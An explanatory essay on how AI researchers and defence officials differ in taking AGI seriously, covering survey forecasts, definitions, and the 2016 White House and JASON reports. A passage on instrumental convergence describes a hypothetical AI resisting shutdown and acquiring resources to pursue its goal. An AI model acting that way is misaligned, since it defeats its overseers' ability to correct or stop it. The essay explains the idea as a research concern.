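# How AI Scientists and Policymakers Differ in Taking Advanced AI Seriously

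## What it means to take advanced AI seriously

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks for which people use intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Most AI systems have done only one such task. Some AI scientists have always wanted a machine that could do nearly all of them, and some expect machines to go on to far exceed human ability. Defence and foreign ministries have reason to care whether these scientists are right. In the 2010s, observers often complained that scientists would at least discuss the prospect of such machines, while officials dismissed it as science fiction. This complaint is hard to check because "such machines" could refer to several kinds of machine, and taking them seriously could mean several attitudes.

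### The machines in question

Narrow AI performs one task or a limited range of tasks, however well. The usual example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites it as a narrow system with "Virtuoso" skill, one level below the top of a scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Chatbots fit neither term neatly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, calls a system "general-purpose AI" if it can adapt to tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

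"Matches people" leaves open which people and which tasks, and writers differ on both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at roughly the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult, splits cognition into ten domains and adapts human psychological tests to score machines on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists a much harder standard, which requires the machine to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The scheme that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 judges performance and does not require consciousness,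 as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes.

Surveys of AI researchers use a more precise term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The core wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so answers can be compared over time. A companion question asks about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. Researchers date the two milestones about seventy years apart, even though they sound nearly identical. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for a lower bar, a machine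 that can do most human professions as well as a typical human.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. A program that beats every living Go player is not superintelligent, because it is superhuman only at Go. *From AGI to ASI* adds that the first AGI would already surpass people at many tasks, since existing models do, so nobody should expect a period in which machines and people are equally capable.

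### Who counts as a scientist, and who as a policymaker

A scientist here means someone who does AI research. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year to take a survey, and 2,778 responded. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who have chosen to work on general intelligence are probably open to it, whatever the rest of the profession thinks.

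AI scientists' views also differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 long interviews. Researchers at the leading AI companies regularly talked with colleagues about machines that improve themselves, and their superiors encouraged these conversations, while the academics were systematically sceptical. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how widespread this division is, but they give reason not to treat "AI scientists" as one body of opinion.

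Policymakers are the officials, officers, legislators and advisers who make or shape public policy, here mainly in defence and foreign affairs. This group has no sharp boundary either. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 "national security practitioners" for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% were current or former members of the US government, but the sample also included academic and technical experts.

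Some people belong to both groups. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that do technical work on what AI models can do, so a scientist there is also an official. Staff at AI companies write policy papers and advise ministers. Others come to AI from government. Jim Mitre advised the US deputy secretary of defense on data and AI and directed the work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy before speaking on AGI, according to the career summary in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). His degrees are in law and business. Anyone comparing the two groups has to decide how to classify such people, and in a sample of a hundred that choice can change the result.

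### Five attitudes under one word

At a minimum, openness to advanced AI means being willing to treat it as a real possibility that deserves examination. People who praise or lament this openness usually mean more than that, and they conflate five attitudes: accepting that advanced AI is possible, assigning it a probability, estimating when it will arrive, judging it worth preparing for now, and being willing to say so in public.

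The least demanding way to take advanced AI seriously is to accept that AGI is possible, in the sense that no law of nature forbids it. Someone can accept this and still think the chance of AGI arriving this century is negligible.

People give different forecasts when asked for the probability of AGI by a given year than when asked for a date. Suppose F(t) is a person's probability that AGI has arrived by year t. The answer to "How likely is AGI by 2040?" is F(2040), and the answer to "By what year is there an even chance?" is the year at which F(t) reaches 0.5. A perfectly consistent respondent would reveal the same curve either way. But when Grace and colleagues put the first kind of question to half their sample and the second kind to the other half, the even-chance point for HLMI was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. In addition, a person whose curve never reaches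 0.5 can give a probability but has no median date.

People can prepare for AGI without agreeing on how likely it is. An article for *The Dispatch*, excerpted on the website of the Washington security think tank CNAS (2025), starts from the premise that "no one knows whether AGI is possible" and then turns to which prudent steps to take now. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners routinely draw up responses to a contingency while still arguing about how likely it is. Some American policymakers already treat these questions separately. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes them as wanting a standard definition of AGI, an understanding of how likely and how large its risks are, and policies to prepare for it.

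People's willingness to talk about advanced AI in public depends on their audience as well as their beliefs. An engineer whose manager encourages talk of self-improving machines risks nothing by joining in, but an official who raises them at a budget hearing, or a professor in a sceptical department, might risk a lot. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept every response confidential and published only aggregate results and unattributed quotations, so the answers they collected should be closer to private belief than a speech or a strategy paper would be.

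How likely someone thinks AGI is may not match how openly they discuss it or whether they want policy to address it, as two hypothetical people illustrate. Hale, who works in a defence ministry, gives AGI a 10% chance by 2040 and wants contingency plans drafted this year, but never mentions the subject outside the ministry. Okafor, a university researcher, gives it a 60% chance by the same date and says so on every panel he joins, but thinks policy should ignore it.

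| Attitude | Hale, official | Okafor, researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Probability by 2040 | 10% | 60% |
| Year of an even chance | After 2040 | Before 2040 |
| Worth preparing for now | Yes | No |
| Says in public that it is possible | No | Yes |

Whether Okafor or Hale seems to take AGI more seriously depends on the measure. Okafor would seem to take it far more seriously in a survey of timelines, but Hale would come out ahead in a count of contingency plans. Someone searching for public statements would find none from Hale and conclude that her ministry had never thought about AGI.

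Hale and Okafor can both be rational. Let p be the probability of AGI in the period, L the expected loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, r the fraction of that loss which planning now would prevent, and c the cost of the planning. Preparation is worthwhile when p × L × r is greater than c. Suppose L is 100 units and c is 1. Hale puts p at 10% and thinks early plans would prevent 30% of the loss, so she gets 0.10 × 100 × 0.30 = 3 and plans. Okafor puts p at 60% but r at only 1%, because he thinks nobody can write a useful plan for a machine whose design is unknown. He gets 0.60 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.6 and does not plan. Their disagreement over policy is mostly about r, which timeline surveys do not measure.

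### What researchers and policy documents mean by "AI"

The two groups may not mean the same thing by "AI". *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) tested this by sorting definitions with a grid from the standard textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who has also argued at length that dismissing advanced AI is a mistake. One axis separates definitions about thinking from definitions about behaviour. The other separates definitions that compare the machine with a human from those that compare it with an ideal, such as correct inference or success at a specified goal. A machine that meets the ideal may work in ways no person would.

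Krafft and colleagues ran two surveys in May and July 2019, recruiting mostly through AI mailing lists and keeping only people who called themselves AI researchers or had published at one of five major conferences. In the first survey, 98 researchers rated whether six technologies were AI, and 18 of them also wrote their own definitions. In the second, 86 researchers chose the best of four ready-made definitions and said which type of characteristic mattered most. The team also collected 40 English-language policy documents from 2017 to 2019 from an international inventory of AI ethics guidelines and coded their definitions on the same grid.

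Researchers tended to define AI by technical function. Of their 18 written definitions, 72% were of the ideal type, and in the second survey 65% preferred an ideal-type example. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions compared machines with human thought or behaviour. A cruder check gave a similar result, with the word "human" appearing in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of the documents'. American defence bodies also tended to compare machines with humans, judging by the definitions quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017). Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

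The evidence about researchers comes mostly from the second survey, which covered only eighteen people, and the two coders who classified their definitions at first agreed on only 56% of them. The policy evidence is weak for a different reason: Krafft and colleagues studied documents instead of people because, they explain, policymakers are harder to reach than researchers. The documents came from governments, campaigners and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, so technologists may well have written some of the "policy" definitions. The examples in the second survey also don't fit a clear division between two cultures. The human-behaviour definition came from the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, and the ideal-behaviour one from the European Commission. The study supports only a difference in emphasis between two bodies of text, with plenty of overlap.

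Contrary to the complaint of the 2010s, Krafft and colleagues worried that regulators would think too much about the future and neglect systems already in use, because definitions built on human likeness suit hypothetical future machines better than existing ones. More of the researchers they surveyed agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI research and development (83%) than said the same of a threat to humanity's existence (42%). Still, how people define AI is weak evidence of what they believe about it. A person who thinks "AI" means a machine with a human-like mind might expect one soon, or might dismiss the whole subject as fiction for that reason.

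### Disagreeing in words only

In the first survey, for example, 80% of researchers agreed that licence plate readers are an AI technology. Earlier work by members of the same team had found that city government employees did not class them as AI. The two groups may still have agreed about what the cameras do. But if a reporter had asked whether the police use AI, the researchers would have said yes and the city employees no, and the reporter would have concluded that officials are behind the times.

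Differing definitions of AGI can also make either side seem to take it more seriously than the other. Suppose that an official uses RAND's economic definition and predicts AGI in 2035, while a researcher defines it as a machine that equals the best specialist in every field and predicts 2060. They may expect exactly the same machines in the same years. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters may be talking about different stages: when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when ordinary products use it, or when it visibly affects the economy and security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

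A simple way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word, describe what the machine can do, and see whether people still disagree. This would resolve some of the disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when the definition is fixed.

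### A claim that evidence could refute

The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describes a national conversation about AI that is "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". That description may be fair, but it cannot be tested because it does not specify a belief, a population or a measure. A testable version is that, when given the same description of a machine in the same year, a smaller share of defence and foreign-policy officials than of AI researchers will say that the machine is a real possibility and deserves examination. Each of the other attitudes needs its own comparison, since officials could rank below researchers on probability and above them on preparation, as Hale does.

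Both groups must see the same wording and receive the same promise of confidentiality. Asking about occupations instead of tasks can move an answer by decades. The samples must also resemble the professions they stand for. More than 93% of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which is surely not true of officials in general, so a sample like theirs can't stand in for policymakers. The samples must also be large enough. With a random hundred people in each group and opinion near an even split, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points, so a five-point gap would not show that the groups differ.

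Confirming the claim would not show that cognitive biases (systematic errors in how people process information) cause the gap. Ignorance, self-interest or the demands of an official's job could produce the same numbers. It also would not show that officials are wrong, since that depends on the merits of the case for advanced AI, not on who believes it.

No survey of this kind seems to exist for the 2010s. As late as October 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) described "limited empirical research" on how national security actors perceive AGI and prepare for it. The evidence for the 2010s therefore consists of survey answers from researchers but mostly speeches, strategies and reports from policymakers. The views of an official who thought as Hale does would not appear in it.

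## What AI researchers have believed

AI researchers' views are much better documented than policymakers'. Since 2012, several teams have asked researchers when machines will match or outdo people. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists its rounds.

### Six surveys, 2012 to 2024

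Small surveys go back to 2009, but accounts of the subject usually start with the one Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. About 31% of the people they invited replied. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the chance of HLMI, in their less demanding sense, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. People who worked on AGI gave the earliest dates, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes, and were also the largest group of respondents. The 2040 median was therefore probably earlier than other AI researchers would have given.

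In 2016, Grace and four colleagues surveyed ordinary researchers instead. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (21%). The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine. The researchers who didn't reply had more citations on average and had been in the field longer. This probably didn't bias the results much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a respondent gave.

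The 2061 date is the year in which respondents' average probability of HLMI reached 50%, not the median respondent's answer. Each person gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the aggregate forecast is an even chance by 2060, although two of the three think HLMI by then is less likely than not.

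Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in late 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people they invited took part. The survey asked about machines that could do "every or almost every task" that people can do now, a slightly easier standard than HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an even chance of such machines by 2060. Researchers contacted for the first time held much the same views as the 2016 respondents.

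The date had still hardly moved when AI Impacts repeated its survey in summer 2022. The published paper gives 2060, while the preliminary account, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives 2059. In October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress, Grace and colleagues found that the date for an even chance had moved up to 2047. They had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

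AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Respondents now gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042.

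| Fielded | Population | Replies (rate) | What the machine must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups, including AGI conference-goers and the 100 most cited AI authors | 170 (31%) | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | Every or almost every task humans can do now | 2060 |
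| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%), 1,580 analysed | As in 2016 | 2042 |

The latest forecast, 2042, rests on answers given before 2025, which makes it old evidence in a fast-moving field. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies, who are among the closest to the most advanced systems, are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its invitations. Interviews with company researchers and academics suggest that the company researchers expect faster progress. If so, 2042 is probably later than the date the profession as a whole would give.

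Large surveys usually get low response rates, and about 10% is normal for one sent to 20,000 people, so the falling rates are less worrying than they look. People fascinated by advanced AI might have been more likely to reply, but only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the replies, though it also means that most of the forecast dates came from people who had not thought much about the question.

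### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

AI researchers' forecasts can vary widely with the wording of the question. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another random subset of 774 about the full automation of labour. The two definitions set the same conditions, but HLMI referred to every task and full automation of labour to every occupation. Respondents' forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

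The researchers' combined answers put these dates in the wrong order, with full automation 69 years after HLMI. HLMI means that machines can do every task, and full automation means that they can do every occupation. Since occupations are made of tasks, full automation cannot come after HLMI. A consistent person must therefore think full automation by any given year is at least as likely as HLMI by that year.

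A narrow reading of "task" could only partly explain the answers. A surgeon's job includes deciding what to do next and noticing when something has gone wrong, and respondents might not have counted these as tasks. Machines could then master every task on a list and still not be able to do the job. But the definition covers every task, and it is hard to see why organising the tasks should take machines another two generations.

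Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This is probably not the main cause, because its effect should grow over time as the risk of war or collapse builds up, and the forecasts already differed in the early years. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years after it.

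The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before people estimated when full automation would arrive, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last to go and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read a single abstract sentence about tasks. If so, much of the gap comes from how the questions were framed.

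The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect to build machines that are better than people at everything and then leave them unused for several generations. Different people gave the two dates, so perhaps no single researcher expects this. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. Many respondents would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions without noticing the connection.

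Surveys in other years found the same pattern as the 2023 survey. The forecast date for full automation was 77 years later than the date for HLMI in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 56 years later in 2024. This gap is large compared with real changes of opinion. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier over one of the most eventful years in the history of AI, while asking about occupations instead of tasks made the answer 69 years later.

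Most reports of the survey give only the HLMI date. AI Impacts conceded in its 2022 account that its headline forecast was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published in 2024, Tom Adamczewski recommends pooling the two sets of answers. Pooling includes the answers about full automation, but it averages two answers that cannot both be right, and the resulting date might not match what anyone believes.

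### How firm the dates are

The researchers' other answers were also inconsistent. For example, they do not seem to have based their forecasts for HLMI on their forecasts for particular abilities. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, while the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved an average of one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later forecasts in 2023 than in 2016, although the forecast for HLMI was earlier.

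Researchers' estimates of disaster vary much less with wording than some of their other answers do, so their answers about advanced AI are not all noise. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), every respondent who finished the 2023 survey answered two of four questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. According to Portfolio, the median for a general question about extinction or permanent loss of human power had risen from 5% to 10% by late 2024.

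This stability could be misleading, because many people use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues mention another study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Their estimates were much lower when the question included example odds for other rare events. AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that the way a question is asked doesn't affect their answers.

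The direction of change is more trustworthy than any single forecast date, because a flaw in the wording affects every round of the survey alike and should largely cancel out when rounds are compared. The dates for both HLMI and full automation moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024, so researchers did come to expect advanced AI sooner. But most of them seem to settle on a specific date only when asked, influenced by what the questionnaire has just made them think about.

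### Divisions among researchers

Researchers also disagree more than an average shows. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The difference persisted in 2022 and 2023. Both groups publish at the same conferences, and many graduates of Asian universities work outside Asia, so the reason can't simply be that one group knows the research and the other doesn't.

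Sceptics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, an AAAI panel asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This is good evidence that a large part of the field did not share the AI companies' confidence in their methods, but poor evidence that researchers think AGI is remote, because the panel did not ask when AGI would arrive. Someone who expected a new idea to lead to AGI in 2030 would also have answered that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

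A smaller and more recent poll shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 22.3% thought it already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The last two groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Some of them may have contradicted themselves, but the others expect the breakthrough soon. A news site's poll of 103 people is weak evidence of what the profession believes.

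Researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments about advanced AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is too far off to worry about, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, an idea central to the case that advanced AI could be dangerous. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a system whose only purpose is to run trains on time has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot run trains when it is off.

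The experts who were least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. He may be right, but people who already worry about advanced AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could explain their familiarity. Experts who don't know the term also aren't always indifferent, since 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

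The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) agreed that AI could recursively improve itself but disagreed about when this might happen and what to do about it. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the large 2023 survey, the median respondent saw an "even chance" that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, is broadly correct.

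Researchers mostly worry about risks other than catastrophe, though. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 83% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers' everyday worries are more ordinary than the public debate suggests. This doesn't contradict their estimates of catastrophe, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more often about deepfakes.

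### A panel that has underestimated progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts that includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. It compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

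The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts dates. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. If one person held both views, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. It would reach 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional probability had risen to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The panel is therefore more cautious, relative to the other surveys, than a direct comparison of dates would suggest.

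The 80% is also easy to misread, because it is the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Such questions need no outside judge, but answering them means predicting opinion as well as technology. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute itself presented 23% in a report as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. It corrected the report after readers objected.

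The panel's views vary nearly as much as those of the AI Impacts respondents. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and the public expects even less.

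The experts have tended to underestimate progress that can already be checked. One survey question concerned a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and rates each task by how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of it reaching 8 hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028.

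The experts' figure for the end of 2026 implies that the length doubles about every seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the same measure. At that rate, the best system would reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours early in 2027, three years before the experts' date. The trend may not continue, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong. But they were forecasting a marked slowdown, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

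This makes 2050 look late, although nobody can say by how much, because a system can improve quickly on software tasks with clear goals and still be unable to do the rest of a professional's job. The panel's experts underestimated progress on this measure, and the superforecasters, who have no career in AI to promote, expected faster progress than the experts did. This undermines the common suspicion that people who study AI exaggerate its prospects. Sarma and colleagues still warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that may well be true of some.

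### The attitudes behind a date

Nearly all of these surveys measure two of the five attitudes called taking advanced AI seriously, namely how probable people think it is and when they expect it. They mostly offer only indirect evidence on whether respondents think AGI is possible at all. A respondent who thinks HLMI impossible could enter 0% for every year in one version of the AI Impacts question, but the other version asks when the chance will reach 90%, which makes that view hard to express. The Cybernews poll asked directly, and 3.9% of its respondents said that AGI cannot be achieved. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never". About 1% said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%, about 4% that it would never reach 50%, and 16.5% that it would never reach 90%. Outright denial was rare in both samples, though neither represents the whole profession.

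In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the share who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. In 2023, 54% also rated a problem described by Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as very important or among the most important in the field. But like the imaginary Okafor, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

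A researcher might support more grants for safety research but think that a defence ministry preparing for advanced AI would only get in the way. In the AI Impacts surveys, the question closest to policy is about the speed of AI progress. In 2024, 34% of researchers said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34% said that slower progress would. The surveys do not report whether researchers think officials should write contingency plans for AGI.

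The surveys are least informative about what researchers are willing to say in public, which was part of the complaint in the 2010s. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, the field had earned a bad reputation for failing to keep futuristic promises, so many academics avoided speculation and stuck to rigorous results. The essay describes them as still somewhat cautious, although they now struggle to name tasks that AI surely won't manage soon. It adds that some, when asked, say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but carry on with their lives as before.

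This is one person's impression of colleagues, but it doesn't fit well with the picture of scientists who talked freely about thinking machines while officials scoffed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, but they did so in a confidential twelve-minute questionnaire. Their answers don't show whether they would have said the same at a conference or to a minister.

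## What defence and foreign-policy officials have said and done

The main evidence of what defence officials thought about AGI in the 2010s is the reports they wrote or paid for. For later years, there are also laws and public statements. These documents show what an institution was willing to endorse, but they are a poorer guide to what individuals believed, because many people review a report and they tend to cut what might embarrass a minister.

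### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a committee of senior officials. It discussed AGI under the name "General AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the main passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The officials wrote that a "broad chasm" separated narrow AI from General AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little progress. They expected General AI to be at least decades away.

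The officials took this forecast from what they described as the consensus of the "private-sector expert community", and said that they concurred. It was also close to the middle of researchers' opinion, since the AI researchers surveyed that year gave HLMI an even chance by 2061. But by saying "at least decades", the officials left out the early end of the range. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was already available, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022. A defence planner would normally want to know about a one-in-ten chance of something that important.

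Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quotes the officials' most dismissive-sounding passage, in which they wrote that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. It should address the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Someone who thinks AGI quite likely, like the imaginary Okafor, could accept this argument.

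MIRI called the result "very promising", though it had more reason than most to be disappointed. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage saying that many people compare the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public. This was a guess, but if he was right, the report is evidence of what officials would say in public and not of what they believed.

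### What scientists told the Pentagon

Three months later, the US Department of Defense received a more sceptical report from JASON, an independent group of elite scientists that has long advised the American government, often on secret matters. In 2016, the Pentagon's research and engineering office was sponsoring the study, which had AGI in its title. Steven Aftergood, who first reported on it, says in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* that JASON writes its reports only because the department asks and pays for them.

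JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* describes AGI as a small research area, measured by either people or money. JASON thought that AGI's ambitious goal had given it more visibility "among futurists, science fiction writers, and the public" than it had earned. Neural networks had transformed AI since 2010, but the gains were in specific tasks. According to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". Motherboard explains that even AlphaGo's victories did not count as a breakthrough in general machine cognition, because they relied on training a network to give a suitable output for each input.

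JASON also thought the word "autonomy" misled people. It can mean free will, or it can mean following complicated rules in response to complicated sensor data, as an automatic system does. Existing weapons were autonomous only in the second sense. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, JASON said these weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. The department risked confusing the public by calling them autonomous.

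JASON concluded that fears like those of Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat", came from dire predictions about one small field and did not match where AI was advancing fastest. It advised the Defense Department to keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and spend more on AI that helps people do their jobs. It also recommended that knowledgeable staff track whichever areas of AI were moving fastest.

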